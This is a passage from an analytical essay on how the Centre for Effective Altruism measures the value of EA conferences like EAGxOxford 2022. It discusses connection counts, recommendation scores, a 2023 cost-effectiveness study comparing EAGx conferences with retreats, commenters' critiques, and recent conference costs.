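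At least two people who had never come across AI safety or EA before attending these events in the spring went on to MLAB that summer, a machine-learning bootcamp run by the alignment organisation Redwood Research. This is arguably better evidence of recruitment than CEA's example, because the attendee in that example was already at an EA conference and would probably have applied to something anyway. However, these are only two people, and they might have found the field some other way. The events they attended also ran regularly over several months, while the conference lasted a single weekend.

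The founders later added a note saying that they no longer endorsed everything in their account and had significantly changed their objectives and thinking. They also made the longer document behind the account private. They did not specify in the note which parts they rejected, but even in the original account they had doubts about their aim of increasing the number and quality of technical people going into AI safety research. They also worried that recruiting people already interested in AI made the group's thinking less diverse. The attendance figures are probably still sound, but their recruiting advice deserves more caution.

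The group's work seems to have continued under other names. The group gave a contact address at AI Safety Hub. LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London, previously ran as AI Safety Hub Labs, so it may have grown out of the students' Labs. In Oxford, the likely successor is the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). According to its *About Us* page, OAISI began as the safety and governance team of OxAI and became independent in summer 2024. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) advertised a free two-week technical bootcamp for that summer, the fourth it had organised, which was open to people who weren't Oxford students. Earlier participants have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs, and jobs at Anthropic and Redwood Research.

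## How CEA measured the value of such conferences

CEA mainly judges its conferences by how many connections attendees make. A connection is a person whom an attendee now feels comfortable asking for a favour. Attendees can count people they already knew but wouldn't have felt comfortable asking before. At the end of the event, CEA surveys attendees on how many connections they made and multiplies the average answer by the number of attendees.

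CEA's *The best EA Global yet?* (2022) estimates how many new connections people made at EA Global in London in October 2021. In-person attendees reported an average of 10.24 each, and online attendees reported 2.41. With about 900 people attending in person and 630 online, that makes roughly 10,700 connections. CEA worried that the keenest attendees would both make more connections and be more likely to fill in the survey, which would inflate the total. But 74 per cent of in-person attendees answered, and those who did so before CEA offered free books as a reward did not report more connections than the rest, so the bias in the in-person figure is probably small.

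The multiplication is a bigger problem. CEA had doubled the in-person side of the London conference at short notice, and credited this decision with about 3,900 extra connections. That figure assumes each person would have made just as many connections at a conference half the size, so a larger conference nearly always scores higher on this measure.

### Oxford's score

CEA also asks attendees how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend the event to a friend or colleague with similar interests. According to Ollie Base's July 2022 update (posted under the name OllieRodriguez), all ten community events so far that year, including EAGxOxford, scored over 8. Base did not give EAGxOxford's exact score or its number of connections, and the number of connections is hard to find elsewhere.

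A score over 8 is good, but CEA's conferences nearly always get one. The organisers of the Boston conference, held a week after Oxford's, reported 8.99, and 70.6 per cent of respondents gave a 9 or a 10. *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* reports an average of 9.02 for that year's three EA Globals. The EAGxCambridge organisers reported 8.7 in 2023. People who apply to a conference and give up a weekend for it are likely to enjoy it, and first-timers may be especially grateful.

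SEADS, a group that analysed CEA's conference surveys from 2016 to 2020 on CEA's behalf, found that attendees' scores were more closely linked to feeling welcome and meeting new people than to enjoying the talks. Oxford's attendees therefore probably had a friendly and sociable weekend, but the scores don't show whether any of them then did something different with their careers.

### Quantity and quality

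A commenter called Nuno objected under the early 2022 post that CEA was measuring the quantity of connections and not their quality. Nuno imagined a conference attended only by juniors, who are looking for opportunities, and seniors, who have opportunities to give. If the number of juniors doubled, juniors would meet many more juniors, and seniors might meet fewer of each other. Contacts between juniors and seniors could increase or decrease, because seniors might have to talk to more people before finding a good match.

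To get a rough sense of the size of the problem, suppose 100 seniors and 400 juniors attend, people meet at random, and everyone makes ten mutual connections. Now suppose the organisers admit another 400 juniors.

| Pairs who connect (rounded) | With 400 juniors | With 800 juniors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior and junior | 1,600 | 3,556 | +122% |
| Junior and senior | 800 | 889 | +11% |
| Senior and senior | 100 | 56 | −44% |
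| All pairs | 2,500 | 4,500 | +80% |

CEA's measure would rise by 80 per cent, but the average junior would connect with 1.1 seniors instead of two. Real attendees choose their meetings from profiles, which could reduce this effect, or worsen it if every junior writes to the same few seniors. A student who wants to enter AI safety probably needs at least one contact who already knows the field.

Nuno had been to several EA Globals and thought the average participant in London was noticeably less promising than in earlier years, but admitted that becoming more senior might explain some of this. Nuno also suspected that connections made at such events are "a bit fake", and suggested asking people a few months later whether they had followed up on them.

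Base replied that CEA basically agreed. The number of connections was one of the decent proxies it could measure, and the team was working on ways to capture which connections led to something useful. Base added that about 80 per cent of attendees in 2021 had made an important professional connection, such as a possible employer or collaborator, and that this share was much the same as at previous conferences. This is some evidence against dilution, but a person needs only one such connection to count towards the 80 per cent, so the number per person could still have fallen.

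Another commenter defended larger conferences, arguing that if the extra juniors are as promising as the others, seniors can still find equally good matches and the total value shouldn't fall. Even if quality drops somewhat, the gains to 500 new people could outweigh the losses to the original 500. The commenter added that a small conference has to reject people who would be valuable but are poor at networking, and that rejection hurts. Nuno thought these were good points but still found a fall in average quality the most natural explanation.

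They were partly talking about different things. In the invented example, the total number of junior–senior pairs goes up a little, as the defender of large events would expect, but each junior's share of the seniors nearly halves. Which matters more depends on what the additional juniors go on to do, and a count of connections doesn't measure that.

### The study of conferences in late 2022

In 2023, Base compared EAGx conferences with seven small CEA-funded retreats in a study for CEA, *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* The study covered only events from the second half of 2022, so it left out EAGxOxford.

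Base surveyed attendees in February and March 2023, three to eight months after their events, and about 500 replied. About 90 per cent of the replies came from EAGx attendees, roughly one in eight of whom answered. Base also asked the organisers what they would have done without CEA's support.

The best-known result is a cost of about $152 per "counterfactual" connection. The calculation starts with the roughly $2.6 million it cost to run five EAGx conferences. Including staff and organiser time, the total was $3.14 million, or about $880 for each of the 3,568 attendees.

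To estimate the number of connections, Base averaged the figures attendees reported at the end of each conference and in the later survey, and multiplied by attendance. Base then estimated from the organisers' answers that about 16 per cent of the value would have happened without CEA, and subtracted that share. With an attendance of 3,568 and an overall average of 7.1 connections each, this comes to 3,568 × 7.1 × 0.84, or about 21,300. Base calculated each event separately and got 20,667. Dividing $3.14 million by 20,667 gives $152 per connection.

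"Counterfactual" here means only that Base discounted for the chance that the conference would have happened without CEA's support, not for the chance that two attendees would have met some other way. Base also thought 16 per cent was too low, because some organisers claimed to have no other possible funders when they probably did.

Base lists five in-person conferences, in Australia, Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley, but the average of 7.1 must also include EAGxVirtual, since in-person attendees reported 7.8 and virtual ones 3.7. EAGxVirtual cost only $50 to $80 per person, so if the totals for cost and attendance include it as well, an in-person conference like Oxford's would have cost more than $880 per person.

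| | EAGx conferences | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 |
| Total cost | $3.14 million | $203,000 |
| Cost per head | $880 | $1,573 |
| New connections per person | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Share of value expected without CEA | 16% | 35% |
| Cost per counterfactual connection | $152 | $310 |
| "Impactful" connections per person | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost per counterfactual impactful connection | $378 | $797 |

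An "impactful" connection is one that might help someone have an impact sooner, for example by leading to a job or a collaborator. People at retreats reported about as many of these as people at conferences, but retreats cost nearly twice as much per head. Base's best guess was that EAGx conferences were about 1.8 times as cost-effective as retreats, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 3. Almost all of the estimated difference comes from the cost per head.

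These may have been expensive retreats. An organiser from EA Netherlands replied that the most expensive of three retreats there had cost €260 a head, excluding staff time, and that attendees at the group's retreats made 4.6 connections on average. Another commenter had been to about five EA conferences and, six months later, would have asked almost nobody from them for a favour. The same commenter still considered nearly everyone from a retreat a decade earlier a friend. Base, though, trusted the connections figure more than the other measures because people gave about the same number months later. This partly answers Nuno, since people still felt able to ask for favours, but the survey didn't establish whether they had asked for any.

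In July 2023 CEA announced that it would stop funding retreats and other small events while continuing to support EAGx. Base's *CEA Community Events Retrospective* attributes this partly to the study and partly to a shortage of money.

### A few people, most of the points

Since connections are only a means to an end, Base also read every written answer about what people had gained and gave it a score:

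| Points | What the attendee reported |
|---|---|
| 50 | Starting a project in an EA cause area |
| 20 | Getting an internship, job or full-time grant at an EA-aligned organisation |
| 10 | Shifting focus to an EA cause area |
| 5 | Meeting a future collaborator |
| 1 | Meeting someone who inspired them to take a cause or opportunity more seriously |

Base then reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. The average was about 1.1 points per person at in-person EAGx conferences. Many answers scored zero. One attendee's connections had been "very useful" in pointing them to resources and programmes, but their answer scored zero because nothing tangible had come of it yet.

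In one of the highest-scoring stories, an EAGxSingapore attendee said that without the conference they would never have received funding for independent alignment research or had the courage to apply to MATS, which accepted them. Another attendee had met AI safety researchers who helped them enter the field and explore research agendas. Base put that answer in the 1 to 5 range.

Base chose a steep scale for scoring the stories, believing that a conference produces most of its value by changing the lives of a few people. The top three stories at each event accounted for 20 to 55 per cent of the points, which fits that belief, but Base admitted that the result was partly built into the scoring.

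A commenter suggested testing this by capping the scores at 5, and Base did so. Only 18 answers had scored higher, all of them from EAGx attendees. The cap raised the cost per point from $1,219 to $1,639 for EAGx, but only from $1,711 to $1,724 for retreats. The points above 5 had therefore made up about a quarter of the EAGx total and nearly all of its lead over retreats. Only about 50 retreat attendees had replied, and a larger sample might have included such high scores too.

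One commenter questioned the weights, saying they would much rather have 50 people inspired to take a cause seriously than one new project. Base replied that "project" meant roughly several months of full-time work by at least two people, and that such scores were rare. A commenter called Isaac raised a deeper concern, that a change of goals may not feel valuable to the person whose goals change. Someone who goes to a conference for another reason and leaves taking AI risk seriously might report only that the weekend was interesting. Base agreed that relying on self-reports was a key limitation. This is a particular problem for judging recruitment, which often consists of changing what people want to do.

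### Learning as well as meeting

Base's companion post, *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?* (2023), used the same survey to sort the benefits by type. Connections ranked high, as expected given that the survey asked about them specifically. But learning ranked higher when Base grouped together learning about careers, learning about causes and finding sessions valuable.

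Base acknowledged that the grouping favours learning. David Moss commented that connections seemed somewhat more important in results from the EA Survey. That survey asked about people's most important connections and lessons, so both results could be right if conferences teach many people something and give fewer people a very important contact. Base still thought organisers should perhaps concentrate on connections, because people can learn about careers online but have few other chances to meet in person.

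This makes the Oxford session on AI governance careers look more important than it would if we only counted connections, because a student could have benefited a lot from it without meeting anyone.

Other parts of the study are harder to apply to Oxford. If Oxford's 560 attendees made 7.8 connections each, like those at the later in-person conferences, they would have made about 4,400 in total, but Oxford's real average could have been well above or below that rate. The concentration of value probably does apply, since there is little reason to expect Oxford to have been different. The person who went on to the SERI and ML Safety Scholars programmes may therefore have accounted for a noticeable part of the conference's value, even though most attendees had no such outcome. But Base mostly scored outcomes by the attendee's own priorities and did not separate them by cause area, so the study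 does not estimate what an EAGx does for AI safety.

### What conferences cost now

The EAGxCambridge organisers estimated 4,200 new connections in March 2023, at a cost of £53 each (then $67), or about £43 without pay for the core organisers. The $152 per connection from Base's study is not directly comparable, because Base excluded connections that CEA could not claim credit for. Including them lowers the figure to about $128. Connections at EAGxCambridge still cost roughly half as much, partly because its organisers limited travel grants.

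Costs have fallen further since then. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports a cost of €387 per attendee, down from €586 at the Dutch conference the year before, while attendance rose 36 per cent. About 70 per cent of the budget went on the venue and catering. *A reflection on EA Global London* puts CEA's cost for its flagship conference in June 2025 at around $850 per person after income from attendees. An EAGx cost about as much per person in late 2022. The London conference was also the largest EA Global yet, with 1,596 people, and received the highest recommendation score, 9.07.

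A ticket to EAGxOxford 2022 cost £40, and students paid nothing. For EAGxOxford 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism suggests a donation of at least £95, or £30 for students, and tells people not to donate if they don't feel able to.

CEA has also begun to track jobs. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, used LinkedIn to count people who had taken part in a CEA programme in the previous three years and now held what CEA considers a high-impact job. The number rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025, mostly because earlier participants had found new jobs. This count is more relevant to recruitment than a count of favours people might ask, but it covers every cause and many CEA programmes, from online courses to EA Global. Li and colleagues also say explicitly that they do not claim CEA caused all these career changes.
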